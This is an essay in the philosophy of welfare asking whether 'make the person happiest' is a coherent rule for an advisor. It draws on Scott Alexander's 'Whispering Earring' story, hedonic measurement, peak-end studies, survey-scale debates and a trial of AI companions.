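# Whether happiness can coherently serve as the target of an advisor's recommendations

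## The happiness advisor and four tests of coherent advice

A happiness advisor is an imaginary advisor that always recommends whichever of a person's options will make that person happiest. The idea belongs to the philosophy of welfare, which studies what is ultimately good for people. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over how much of that good is happiness, and psychologists and economists much later added evidence about what makes people happy and how well they predict it. Most people give this kind of advice now and then ("take the job, you'll be happier there"). But if an advisor gave no other kind, it isn't obvious that its advice would be coherent, or that the person would have a reason to take it.

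### The Whispering Earring

Scott Alexander (2012) described such an advisor in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a very short story he posted on his blog that October, now known as "The Whispering Earring". The earring, a little topaz tetrahedron on a gold wire, lies in the treasure vaults of a city named Til Iosophrang. When someone puts it on, it first whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. From then on, whenever she is making a decision, it offers advice in the form "Better for you if you...", and the advice is always what will make her happiest. It tells her how to succeed at her work if that would make her happiest, or to do the work badly and spend the rest of the day in bed if she would be happiest doing that. The earring is never wrong, but it does not always give the best advice possible, and it won't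 necessarily make anyone king. Alexander promises only that its advice will be better than any idea the wearer would have had without it.

A chronicle within the story covers 274 wearers. It records no wearer who regretted following the advice and none who disobeyed it without regret. This record is awkward because everyone who kept the earring on had disobeyed it at least once.

The advice becomes more detailed as the earring gets to know its wearer. At first it advises only on major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. Later it also recommends a bedtime and a breakfast, and the breakfast turns out to be exactly what the wearer wanted without knowing it. Finally it switches to its own language of hisses and clicks, each of which corresponds to a muscle movement, such as contracting the biceps about thirty-five percent of the way or articulating the letter p. Through habit, the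 wearer's muscles come to respond to the clicks as automatically as a startled person jumps. The wearer typically ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. But the priests who prepare the dead for burial admit, when a visiting sage questions them, that the wearers' brains are deformed. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our reasoning and planning, has wasted away, and the parts that handle reflexes have overgrown. The sage puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends that the city lock it away. The story closes with a comment from another sage, who draws a moral about freedom.

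The story is useful to a philosopher because Alexander stipulates that the earring is always right. This removes the ordinary objection to advice about one's own happiness, that the advisor may be mistaken, so anything that still seems wrong with the earring must have another explanation.

Within days, Alexander wrote a follow-up post, whose key lines a participant quoted in *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)* (2025), a discussion of the story on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Alexander wrote that the parable was "about the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", not about using technology that isn't truly part of oneself, which he would have counted as a kind of dystopianism he dislikes. Few readers seem to have taken it that way. In the copy of the discussion on the site frontpage, one commenter pointed out that Alexander had prefaced this explanation by admitting that the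 parable didn't work. The commenter thought this was because the earring has a mind of its own, so readers naturally see somebody else taking over and hardly see the wearer growing powerful.

By August 2025, when that discussion took place, readers were applying the story to AI. One called it a classic and hoped that the recent rise of AI would bring it more readers. Another had used it on a podcast as a metaphor for programmers who stop thinking when a coding agent does the work. *A market of whispering earrings*, an essay published after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 that same month, treats today's AI assistants as rival earrings and asks what people should hand over to them. Its plot summary, which is not quite reliable, describes a parasite that floods the wearer with reward signals and turns her into a philosophical zombie, a being that acts like a person but experiences nothing. The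 original mentions no reward signals, and when a reader proposed the zombie interpretation in 2012, Scott Alexander answered that he couldn't rule it out but "wouldn't expect that". In 2026 *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* summarised the now common reading as a warning not to hand your agency to a benevolent-seeming optimiser, then argued against it, partly because the wearer may in some sense survive inside the earring.

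### Better for you, and happiest

The earring describes its advice as "better for you", but its rule is to recommend whatever will make the wearer happiest. Alexander moves from the first to the second without comment, and whether that step is justified depends on what welfare is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes welfare, or well-being, as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is good only as a means. Wealth is the usual example of a means, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses it too, because money is worth having for what it brings. Philosophers disagree about what is ultimately good for a person. Parfit (1984) sorted the answers into three kinds in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, and most philosophers still use his classification.

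Hedonists hold that welfare consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Crisp (2016), in *Theories of Well-being*, traces the view to a conversation between Socrates and Protagoras in one of Plato's dialogues, and names Jeremy Bentham as perhaps the best known of its later defenders. The view is appealing because it is hard to say how something could be good or bad for a person if it never makes any difference to what her life is like from the inside. Less appealingly, the same reasoning implies that a man who dies wrongly believing that his children loved him has lost nothing, provided he never learned the truth. For a hedonist, the earring's shift from "better" to "happiest" changes nothing, so long as "happy" means felt happiness, the moment-by-moment quality of experience.

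On a preference-based view, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, or would want if she were better informed. Parfit calls such views desire-fulfilment theories and applies them to a whole life, so a passing whim counts for little against a lasting ambition. Someone who wants above all to finish a history of her village may be doing well on this view even if she is miserable writing it. The deceived father is doing badly, because he wanted his children's love and not merely the belief that he had it. Most defenders add the clause about better information because people often want things that disappoint them. If someone wants only to be happy, the best life for her is the same on this view as on hedonism, but for everyone else the two can differ.

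Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. John White gives a typical list in his writing on the aims of education. It counts knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty as goods, and suffering deception or manipulation and losing one's liberty or dignity as bads. Someone who accepts such a list can object to the earring while accepting all of its predictions, because it may deprive the wearer of several goods on the list and still leave her as happy as promised. It remains difficult to explain what puts an item on the list. If someone has no interest in beauty and gets nothing from it, the claim that beauty makes her life go better can sound like a claim about what the theorist admires.

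The boundaries between the three theories are less clear than this summary suggests. A hedonist thinks pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it, which makes hedonism look like an objective list with one item. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls Parfit's scheme "now-standard" but argues against it, in favour of a more expansive one. The rough division is enough for judging an advisor, because the three theories give different verdicts on the earring.

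None of these theories is about advice, however. Crisp distinguishes two claims called hedonism. The first is the psychological claim that people always pursue what they think will bring them the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The second is about what is good for them. A claim about what an advisor should aim at is a third, and a person can accept any one of the three and reject the others. A dentist can aim at healthy teeth without believing that they are all there is to a good life. Conversely, a convinced hedonist might think an advisor who aimed directly at happiness would be bad at promoting it, and prefer one who talked about work and friends.

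What would be best for someone can also differ from what she has reason to do. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, notes that Parfit's book starts from several distinct concepts, including having a reason to act and what would be best for a person. A woman deciding whether to give a kidney to her brother may agree that keeping it would be better for her and still think she has every reason to give it. So even if hedonism were true and the earring infallible, "better for you if you keep the kidney" might be correct without settling what she should do.

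### The advisor as a rule

The happiness advisor is easier to examine once it is written down. Let *a* stand for an option open to the person, *o* for a way things might turn out, and H(*o*) for how much happiness the person has if they turn out that way. The advisor recommends the option with the highest expected happiness:

E[H | a] = Σ P(o | a) × H(o)

For each option, the advisor multiplies the happiness in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, given that the person takes that option, and adds the results. Suppose a woman can stay in her present job, which will certainly give her a happiness of 55, or take a job in the city, which has a 60 percent chance of giving her 80 and a 40 percent chance of giving her 30. The city job's expected happiness is (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 30) = 60, which is higher than 55, so the advisor recommends it.

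The advice to take the city job is right by the rule, even though she has a four in ten chance of ending up worse off than if she had stayed. An advisor that works with probabilities therefore cannot match the earring's record of no regrets, which would require knowing how things will turn out. The advisor also needs to know *how much* happier one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. If the good outcome in the city is 65 instead of 80, the three outcomes keep the same order, but the city job now comes out at 39 + 12 = 51, and the advisor tells her to stay. Anyone who wants to build such an advisor therefore has to find a scale of happiness on which these differences are meaningful.

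The earring may not follow this rule. Alexander says that it always tells the wearer what will make her happiest, but also that it does not always give the best advice possible. These descriptions are in tension, though perhaps the earring picks the happiest option from a limited menu. On the weakest reading, it only recommends an option with a higher E[H | a] than whatever the wearer would have chosen unaided. That would make it an improver, which is held to a much looser standard than a maximiser. If the wearer's own choice would bring her 40 and four other options are worth 50, 60, 70 and 80, an improver may recommend any of the four, while a maximiser must recommend the one worth 80, however peculiar it is and however small its lead.

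Looseness is safer in one way, since an improver can leave strange options alone. But an improver promises only to beat what the person would have chosen alone, and that baseline can fall. For example, a man without the earring might learn from his mistakes, so that his choices bring him 50 in the first year, 58 in the second and 66 in the third. With the earring he gets 55 every year, but he also gets out of practice, so what he could achieve alone falls from 50 to 48 to 45. The earring's advice beats that baseline every year, yet over the three years he gets 165 instead of the 174 he would have had without it. An early commenter on Scott Alexander's post noticed this possibility and suggested that it might be why the earring begins by asking to be taken off. A maximiser would avoid this loss if it compared whole lives and included "stop listening to me" among the options, but it might not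 if it compared only single decisions.

### Four tests

People can mean several things when they call advice incoherent. Here, advice is coherent if it passes four tests: it rests on one definite ranking, it is consistent over time, it stays true once given, and it gives the person a reason they can recognise. Decision theorists usually reserve the word for something close to the first test, but failing any of the others can be just as serious.

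*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives a version of the standard example of an incoherent ranking. Somebody prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If she starts with an apple, she will pay ten pence to swap it for a quince, ten more to swap the quince for a pear, and ten more to swap the pear for an apple. She then has an apple again and is thirty pence poorer. A friend gives the same sort of advice if he recommends the flat with the garden over the flat near work, the flat near work over the cheap one, and the cheap one over the flat with the garden. The person can't follow all of it. The happiness advisor avoids such loops if every option has a single value of E[H | a], because ranking options by one number can't produce a cycle. But if "happiest" has two meanings that put the options in different orders,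 there is no single number to compare.

Advice can rest on a good ranking every day and still be incoherent over a year. Suppose an uncle urges his niece in January to enrol in a three-year law course, tells her in March to drop it and travel, and in June wants her to enrol again, though nothing has changed and nobody has learned anything new. Each recommendation makes sense alone, but a niece who follows them all gets neither the degree nor much of a trip. If she had found out in February that she hated law, the change of advice would have been fine. One participant in the frontpage copy of the 2025 discussion expected the earring to break down in roughly this way, arguing that it "would go insane" because people want the cake and want to be in shape, which are different aims altogether. That is too quick, because an advisor whose target is happiness only has to work out whether the cake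 will make the person happier, without siding with either desire. The conflict is a bigger problem for an advisor that aims to give people what they want, though the happiness advisor still has to weigh this evening's pleasure against next year's.

Giving advice can make it false. Suppose a radio announcer correctly tells every driver in the county that the coast road is empty. Ten minutes later the road is crowded because drivers heard him and took it. This can also happen with a single listener. A guest who would have loved a party had she expected nothing may be let down after a friend promises her the best night of her life, because the friend predicted how she would feel without the promise. To avoid this, an advisor has to include the effects of its own advice in its forecast.

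The requirement that the reason be recognisable needs the most care, because people can have reasons they don't know about. In Parfit's (2001) example, someone who fails to notice that a canal is frozen has a reason not to jump in, even though a fact he is unaware of can't motivate him. Advice is valuable largely because it points out such facts. So the person need not have the reason in mind beforehand. It is enough that, on hearing it, they could see it as counting in favour of what the advisor recommends, as someone told "Don't jump, it's frozen" immediately could.

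Advice can fail this test in two ways. The reason may be hidden from the person, as when an advisor tells a man to take the second turning on the left and will not or cannot say why. One of the first readers of Scott Alexander's story about the earring proposed in a comment to wear it a day or two a week, and to take it off for a month the first time it recommended something without a plausible rationale. Once the earring had progressed to hisses and clicks, none of its instructions would have come with one. The reason may also be clear but not matter to the person. For example, a careers adviser tells a hospice nurse that she would be happier selling insurance. She thinks he's probably right, but that this has no bearing on what she should do. If she still thinks so after careful reflection, he has told her something true but given her no reason that she recognises.

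Whether advice is coherent is a separate question from whether the person likes it. A dentist who says a tooth must come out gives advice that passes all four tests, and the patient hates it but sees why it is good. The fruit swaps are incoherent even though the woman wants each one at the moment she pays for it. A consistent ranking does not make advice more attractive either. An advisor that ranked every option by how many red socks the person would end up owning would never contradict itself. AI Impacts points out that any behaviour is consistent with coherence in the decision theorist's narrow sense, because there is always some scale of value that ranks that behaviour highest.

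Calling advice incoherent is therefore a different complaint from saying it isn't what you want, and the two need different evidence. To show that advice is incoherent, a critic has to produce a loop, a reversal, a forecast that defeats itself or a reason the person can't recognise. Many of the reactions to the earring instead complain that its advice isn't what the reader wants. In 2012, one reader quoted the line about doing a bad job and going home to bed, and wanted to throw the earring into the nearest volcano. Nothing in that line is inconsistent, and the reader was objecting to happiness as the target. Another reader replied that most wearers end up as pillars of their community, so the earring can't be sending many of them to bed. That is a fair point about how the wearers' lives turn out, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the earring's own rule would require it to send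 a person to bed for good if that made them happiest.

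## Which happiness the advisor is to maximise

An advisor that ranks options by a single number can't recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A, but somebody has to choose what the number measures. People call themselves happy because of how they feel right now, how they remember last summer, or how they think their life is going. These usually agree closely enough that nobody asks a friend which one she means, but they can favour different choices, even about how to spend a free Saturday.

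### Three ways to spend a Saturday

Suppose a woman is choosing between a day in her garden (A), a wet hill walk that ends in sunshine at a good pub (B), and a short lunch with an old friend (C). The advisor correctly forecasts how she will feel in each hour, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Option | Hour by hour | Total | Mean | Average of best and last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, garden | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
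| B, hill walk | 3, 3, 3, 9, 9 | 27 | 5.4 | 9 |
| C, lunch | 8, 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The totals rank the options A, B, C, and the means rank them C, A, B. The last column, which is roughly how people remember an episode, ranks them B, C, A. Each ranking is consistent. But suppose the advisor can't choose between the columns, and prefers one option to another when it ranks higher in most of them. A ranks above B on the total and the mean, B above C on the total and the last column, and C above A on the mean and the last column. So the advisor prefers the garden to the hill, the hill to the lunch and the lunch to the garden, like the woman with the apples, pears and quinces, although it knows exactly how she will feel in every hour. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can be circular in this way even when every voter is consistent.

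If the advisor adds the three scores instead of taking a majority vote among them, its recommendation depends on the unit of time used for the total. With one-hour units, the sums are 42 for the garden, 41.4 for the hill and 32 for the lunch, so she gardens. With two-hour units, they are 27, 27.9 and 24, so she goes up the hill. With ten-hour units, they are 15, 17.1 and 17.6, so she has lunch. An advisor that settles on a unit, or on a set of weights, will never contradict itself. But any of the three options can win depending on the weights, and how she would feel doesn't determine which weights are right.

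### Adding up moments

The total has the most fully developed theory of the three measures. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) start from how pleasant or unpleasant a single moment is and ask when the value of a longer period equals the sum of the values of its moments. They take the idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined a perfect instrument that would record a person's pleasure as a continuous curve. The person's happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line.

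Three conditions have to hold. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling, neither good nor bad, must leave the value of an episode unchanged. Making a moment more pleasant must never make the whole worse. And if one stretch is better than another, putting it in the other's place must improve the whole, whatever comes before and after. Kahneman and colleagues prove that these conditions hold if and only if episodes can be ranked by

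V = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is how the person feels at time t, and v is some function that never decreases and gives neutral feeling the value 0.

The awkward part is v, because the three conditions only require the woman to say which of two moments feels better, while v specifies how much better. If v squares every score, a 9 counts nine times as much as a 3 instead of three times. The garden then comes to 180, the hill to 189 and the lunch to 128, so the hill ranks first. Adding the raw scores without v requires a further condition, that raising the feeling by the same amount for the same length of time in two episodes never changes which of them is better. In effect, going from 3 to 4 has to count for as much as going from 8 to 9, and she can rank all her hours correctly without knowing whether it does.

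The sums in the table also used 0 as the neutral point. If she uses 5 for "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", the advisor must subtract 5 from every hour before adding. The garden is then worth 5, the hill 2 and the lunch 6, so the lunch moves from last place to first. Kahneman and colleagues think people can identify the neutral point fairly reliably, as they can with temperature. Someone who puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report that neither hand feels hot or cold. The example is persuasive for water, but it is less obvious that a dull afternoon and a calm one have the same neutral point.

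A strenuous afternoon walk appeals less to someone who played tennis all morning than to someone who sat at a computer, which seems to violate the condition about swapping stretches. *Back to Bentham?* (1997) replies that the tennis affects how the walk feels, and the walk's score already includes this. This deals with tiredness, but the theory also implies that the order of moments makes no difference. A life that climbs from misery to joy is worth exactly as much as the same life run backwards, which many people find hard to accept. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) doubts that real stretches of life can easily meet the conditions, because the scores would have to capture everything relevant about each moment and each stretch would have to be fully independent of the others. The scale also has to stay the same throughout. *Back to Bentham?* admits that it probably doesn't between infancy and adulthood,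 which is a problem for anyone who wants to add up a whole life.

### Happiness in memory

When people decide whether to do something again, they usually consult their memory of the last time, and memory doesn't add.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students at the University of California to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, each student did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water by about one degree. This was still unpleasant, though less so for most of them. The experimenters varied which trial came first, and the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the long trial was about as bad up to that point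 and then added 30 seconds of discomfort.

The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69 percent) chose the long one. This included 17 of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last half-minute, and five of the other eleven. When the experimenters ran the study again without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial. Most remembered that it was longer, but their choices correlated only weakly with how long they thought each trial lasted (0.16) and strongly with which one they remembered as worse overall (0.80).

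The usual explanation is the peak-end rule: people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last, and largely neglect how long it lasted. In a study of patients at a Toronto hospital who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, that average correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure. The length of the procedure, which varied a lot around a mean of 23 minutes, correlated at 0.03. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. Those patients remembered the procedure as less bad.

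These episodes were short and rather passive, and none mixed pleasure with pain. The 1993 paper doesn't claim that people always ignore duration or that only the peak and the end matter, so applying the rule to a Saturday goes beyond the evidence, and applying it to a marriage goes much further.

Even where the rule holds, an advisor probably should not aim at good memories. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They don't believe anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. In other experiments, people who compared two such records of discomfort side by side nearly always picked the shorter. An advisor who pointed out that the long trial was the short one plus 30 seconds would therefore have given most of the students a reason they could recognise for choosing the short one.

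Memories matter because people go on enjoying them, but a total of happiness over a long enough period already includes that enjoyment. One example in *Back to Bentham?* is a safari in Kenya taken together with the slide shows and storytelling afterwards. If the sum already includes the good of remembering, it is hard to see what remembered happiness adds as a separate target. Remembered happiness can also leave things out. The same paper describes a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The shocks don't make his memories any worse, so an advisor that aimed only at remembered happiness would have no reason to mention them.

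### Tonight or a whole life

The Saturday example slightly disadvantages the lunch, which lasts two hours when the other options last five. If the woman spends the remaining three hours at home, feeling a 6, the lunch option becomes 8, 8, 6, 6, 6, and it comes first on both the total (34) and the mean (6.8). The hill still comes first on the peak-end average, but most of the measures now rank the lunch first, the garden second and the hill last, so the cycle disappears. Over a fixed period, the total and the mean always rank the options the same way, because the mean is the total divided by the same number for every option.

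An advisor should therefore compare options over the same period, but someone has to choose its length. A fourth glass of wine may be best for a person's happiness over the evening but bad for it over the weekend. An advisor that considers only the evening will recommend the glass every night, even though it will correctly tell her each morning that she would have felt better without it.

In a trial with AI companions, the answer depended on when the researchers looked. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to increase or reduce its relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of them for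 five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

Participants reported their mood just before and just after each conversation. Those with a relationship-seeking version felt better afterwards than those with a relationship-avoiding one, by an average of 2.53 percentage points on the mood scale. This benefit shrank somewhat as mood after talking to the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.12 points per session. The fall of 0.04 in the other group could have been chance. The relationship-seeking versions were also 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health, which combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent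 interval −0.05 to 0.05), or in social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). But participants with the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and nearly 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

An advisor that looked only at the next ten minutes would recommend the friendly version, but the trial doesn't show that an advisor with a longer view would recommend the cold one. The lasting effect was about zero, not negative, so someone adding up the month hour by hour would still count many small lifts in mood, less the sadness at parting. The trial is evidence against treating a good mood after a conversation as a sign of lasting benefit. It doesn't show whether either version was better than an evening with friends, because every randomised group talked to an AI.

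Counting the whole life is the natural way to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. Kahneman and colleagues favour giving early and late moments equal weight, partly because discounting later ones makes self-destructive habits look better than they are. But lives differ in length, so the total and the mean can disagree again. Suppose each score in the table now stands for fifteen years, so that A and B live to 75 and C dies at 30 after a happy life.

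If the advisor maximises the total, any extra time even slightly above neutral improves a life. With neutral at 0, sixty years at 8 total 480 and five hundred years at 1 total 500, so the advisor prefers the longer, barely happy life. If it maximises the mean, its advice is worse. For example, a woman of 70 might enjoy every day but have enjoyed her forties more. Each further year would lower her average, so the advisor would prefer her to die as soon as possible. The mean also breaks the first condition for adding moments, because a neutral year lowers the average of a pleasant life.

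In ordinary English, "happiest" fits the mean better than the total. Hardly anyone would call a woman of 90 happier than a woman of 60 just because she has had thirty more years of the same contentment, although she has had more happiness in total. Read literally, then, the earring's rule points towards the mean, which leads to the terrible advice about dying. Most people would presumably switch to the total to avoid that advice, but they would do so because they think a long good life is better than a short one, not because of what "happy" means.

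### Whether the scores can bear arithmetic

Economists disagree about whether to take these numbers at face value, as the discussion so far has done. *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts that for much of the twentieth century they largely gave up on measuring feelings and used "utility" to refer to preferences instead. Interest in happiness returned in the 1970s, and the old doubts about measuring it returned too.

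Surveys often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. A researcher who codes these answers as 2, 1 and 0 and takes averages assumes that the gaps between adjacent answers are equal. Under this coding, a village of ten people who are all pretty happy averages 1, while a village with four very happy people and six not too happy people averages 0.8. But if the upper gap is three times as big as the lower one, the codes should be 4, 1 and 0, and the second village has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.

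Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that real surveys almost never rule out such a reversal. Researchers commonly assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, but this only helps if the curves are equally wide. Suppose the first group has the higher mean, μ₁ against μ₂, but the second has the larger variance, σ₂² against σ₁². Replace every level of happiness h with e^(ch), which stretches the top of the scale. A group's average is now exp(cμ + ½c²σ²), so the second group overtakes the first once c exceeds

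2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

That happens at c = 1 when the means are 1 and 0.8 and the variances are 1 and 1.4. If the first group has the larger variance instead, stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect. In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) used such transformations to reverse nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children and disability. Wherever the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and rejected this every time.

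That last result matters less here. As *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out, assuming that everyone reports happiness in the same way amounts to assuming we can compare happiness between people. An advisor to one woman doesn't need to know whether her 7 means the same as her neighbour's, but it does need her 7 to mean the same in March as in June. It also still needs to know how large the differences in happiness between her scores are.

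One reply to Bond and Lang is to stop comparing averages. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) and *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) use the median instead, the happiness of the person in the middle. Stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so the reversals disappear. This works for comparing groups, but an advisor that maximised the median would be reckless. The woman with the job offer in the city would more likely than not end up at 80, so her median is 80. Her median would still be 80, and the advisor would still tell her to go, even if the bad outcome were the worst misery on the scale.

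Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, instead use the time people take to answer. The faster someone ticks "happy", the further they probably are from the border with "unhappy". Liu and Netzer confirmed this pattern in an online experiment. Response times therefore contain some information about how happiness is spread among people who give the same answer.

In the most thorough reply, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested how people use these scales and found that most treat the gaps between points as equal or nearly equal. They then re-ran the analyses in 73 published papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates, and calculated how uneven the gaps would have to be to reverse the sign of each estimate. About 60 percent of the estimates can change sign if any increasing scale is allowed, but this falls to about 25 percent if only plausible scales are.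 That is a much smaller share than Bond and Lang's argument might suggest, though it is still a lot.

Relative sizes held up less well. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even modest unevenness can greatly change how much income it would take to make up for unemployment. This is a problem for an advisor, because most of its work consists of such trade-offs. If the woman is deciding whether to accept a shorter commute along with a pay cut, the advisor needs to know whether the commute would raise her happiness more than the pay cut would lower it.

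### Life satisfaction and getting what one wants

Asking a person how her life is going, all things considered, avoids the need to add up moments. Survey respondents usually answer on a scale from 0 to 10, which takes less than half a minute. Researchers often call the result "happiness", but it can differ sharply from how the person feels.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, describes a painter who is poor, rejected and miserable, but judges that her life goes better than it would if she became an accountant. An advisor that maximises felt happiness recommends accountancy, while one that maximises life satisfaction recommends that she keep painting, which is also what she wants.

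The paper argues that this is no coincidence. It borrows Parfit's idea of a global desire, a desire about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. In his example, someone injects you with a drug that leaves you with a strong craving for more every morning, and gives you a lifetime's supply. You can satisfy thousands of cravings, but hardly anyone thinks this would make their life better, because on the whole they don't want to live like that. So a plausible preference theory might count only global desires. The paper suggests that when somebody judges how her life is going overall, she can only compare it with how she wants it to go. If that's right, life satisfaction theories and global desire theories are the same theory.

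The philosopher Dan Haybron disagrees, because satisfaction is a state of mind and getting what you want is a state of the world. The father who wrongly believed that his children loved him was satisfied without getting what he wanted. The paper replies that each theory has a version that depends only on the person's state of mind and a version that depends on the state of the world. Heathwood has defended a preference theory on which believing you are getting what you want is enough, and L. W. Sumner has defended a life satisfaction theory on which satisfaction based on false information doesn't count.

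This is a good reply on behalf of the two theories, but an advisor has to pick one of the versions. An advisor that targets only the painter's judgement might do well by letting her believe that a famous collector admires her work, whereas one that targets her getting what she wants needs somebody to actually admire it. But both kinds of advisor ask what she wants from her life and help her towards it, even when it makes her wretched. Someone who measures happiness by life satisfaction has therefore given up most of the difference between a happiness advisor and a preference advisor, perhaps without noticing.

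Another problem with life satisfaction is that if a person's life goes as well as she judges it to, she can improve it just by judging it more generously, even for a reason unrelated to her life. The working paper calls this "automaximisation" and treats it as a refutation of the theory. Most people probably can't decide to be satisfied in this way. But an advisor told to maximise the rating would certainly consider this, and might find it easier to lower someone's standards than to find her a better job.

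A person's judgement of her life can also depend on when she makes it. In another of the paper's examples, someone who was very satisfied with his hard-partying student days decides in old age that his life was going badly back then. On the simple view, the advisor then has two ratings of the same life. Jussi Suikkanen would avoid such swings by asking how a better-informed and more rational version of the person would judge, but comparing a person's present and changed selves is hard on any measure.

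### A choice that happiness cannot make

One reader expected conflicting desires to drive the earring insane, and such desires do pose a problem for an advisor of this last kind. Haybron thinks most people have no settled idea of what matters to them or how to add it up, so any overall judgement of a life is bound to be largely arbitrary. A cellist with a small daughter may rate her life by her playing after a good concert and by her mothering after a missed birthday. If she has never settled how the two compare, the advisor can forecast both ratings perfectly and still not know whether to recommend that she go on tour.

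The working paper answers that people may judge their lives however they like, since that is the point of making them the authority. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the advisor, which needs the cellist to have one judgement, not just the right to make one. Still, the objection applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because many people who want both cake and a smaller waist know which they want more. Conflicting desires leave the advisor without a single target only when the person hasn't ranked them and wouldn't if she thought about it.

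The simplest reply is to fix one measure and ignore the rest. The advisor might maximise total felt happiness over the person's remaining life, on a scale with a stated neutral point and equal gaps between scores. It then has one ranking, and neither the Saturday cycle nor the cellist's indecision can make its advice inconsistent. A happiness advisor can therefore pass the first test of coherent advice.

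The woman with the free Saturday can ask why the advisor uses the total and not the mean. It can't answer that using the total will make her happiest, because an advisor that follows either measure does best by that measure. The garden gives her the higher total, and lunch gives her the higher mean. Agreeing that she should be happy doesn't settle which measure to use. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made felt experience the standard. A hedonist will make that judgement, though hedonism alone doesn't determine how much better a 9 is than an 8. Anyone else could let the woman choose the measure, but then the advice rests on what she prefers.

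A dentist likewise cannot show that healthy teeth matter by pointing to healthy teeth. But the dentist can tell a patient that neglect leads to toothache and expensive crowns, and advises her only about her teeth. The earring gives advice about everything, so a wearer who asks why it should count her happiness in one way rather than another is asking what a good life is.

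## When following the advice changes the person

People's ideas of a good life change, in large part because of their own big decisions. A woman who joins the army at twenty will probably come to admire soldierly virtues and find civilians a bit slack. If she had gone to art school, she might have found the army absurd. Either way, she will judge her decision by standards that she holds partly because of it. Even an advisor that forecasts her happiness perfectly faces this complication, because following its advice may change what makes her happy.

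### Lives that a person can't imagine in advance

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they have one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. They would gain immortality, great strength and new senses, but would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, which modern vampires get from cows and chickens. All their friends have already become vampires. The friends say that life now has a purpose it never had before, but that no human can know what being a vampire is like.

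People usually make big choices by imagining themselves in each possible future and picking the one they prefer. Paul argues that nobody can rationally choose to become a vampire in this way. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, so you can't assign a value to that future. The enthusiasm of friends who have already become vampires doesn't help much, because they now have vampires' preferences.

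Some ordinary choices have the same structure. A traveller in Thailand who has never eaten durian can't choose between durian and pineapple for breakfast by asking which taste she prefers. Some people call durian the king of fruits, and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. Little depends on breakfast, so she can toss a coin. But Paul thinks that a deaf man considering a cochlear implant, or a woman considering her first child, lacks the same kind of knowledge about something that will reshape their life. Paul accepts that they could go by statistics on how such people generally fare, but she finds this unsatisfying because they wanted to decide by what their own future would be like for them. She suggests that they choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become.

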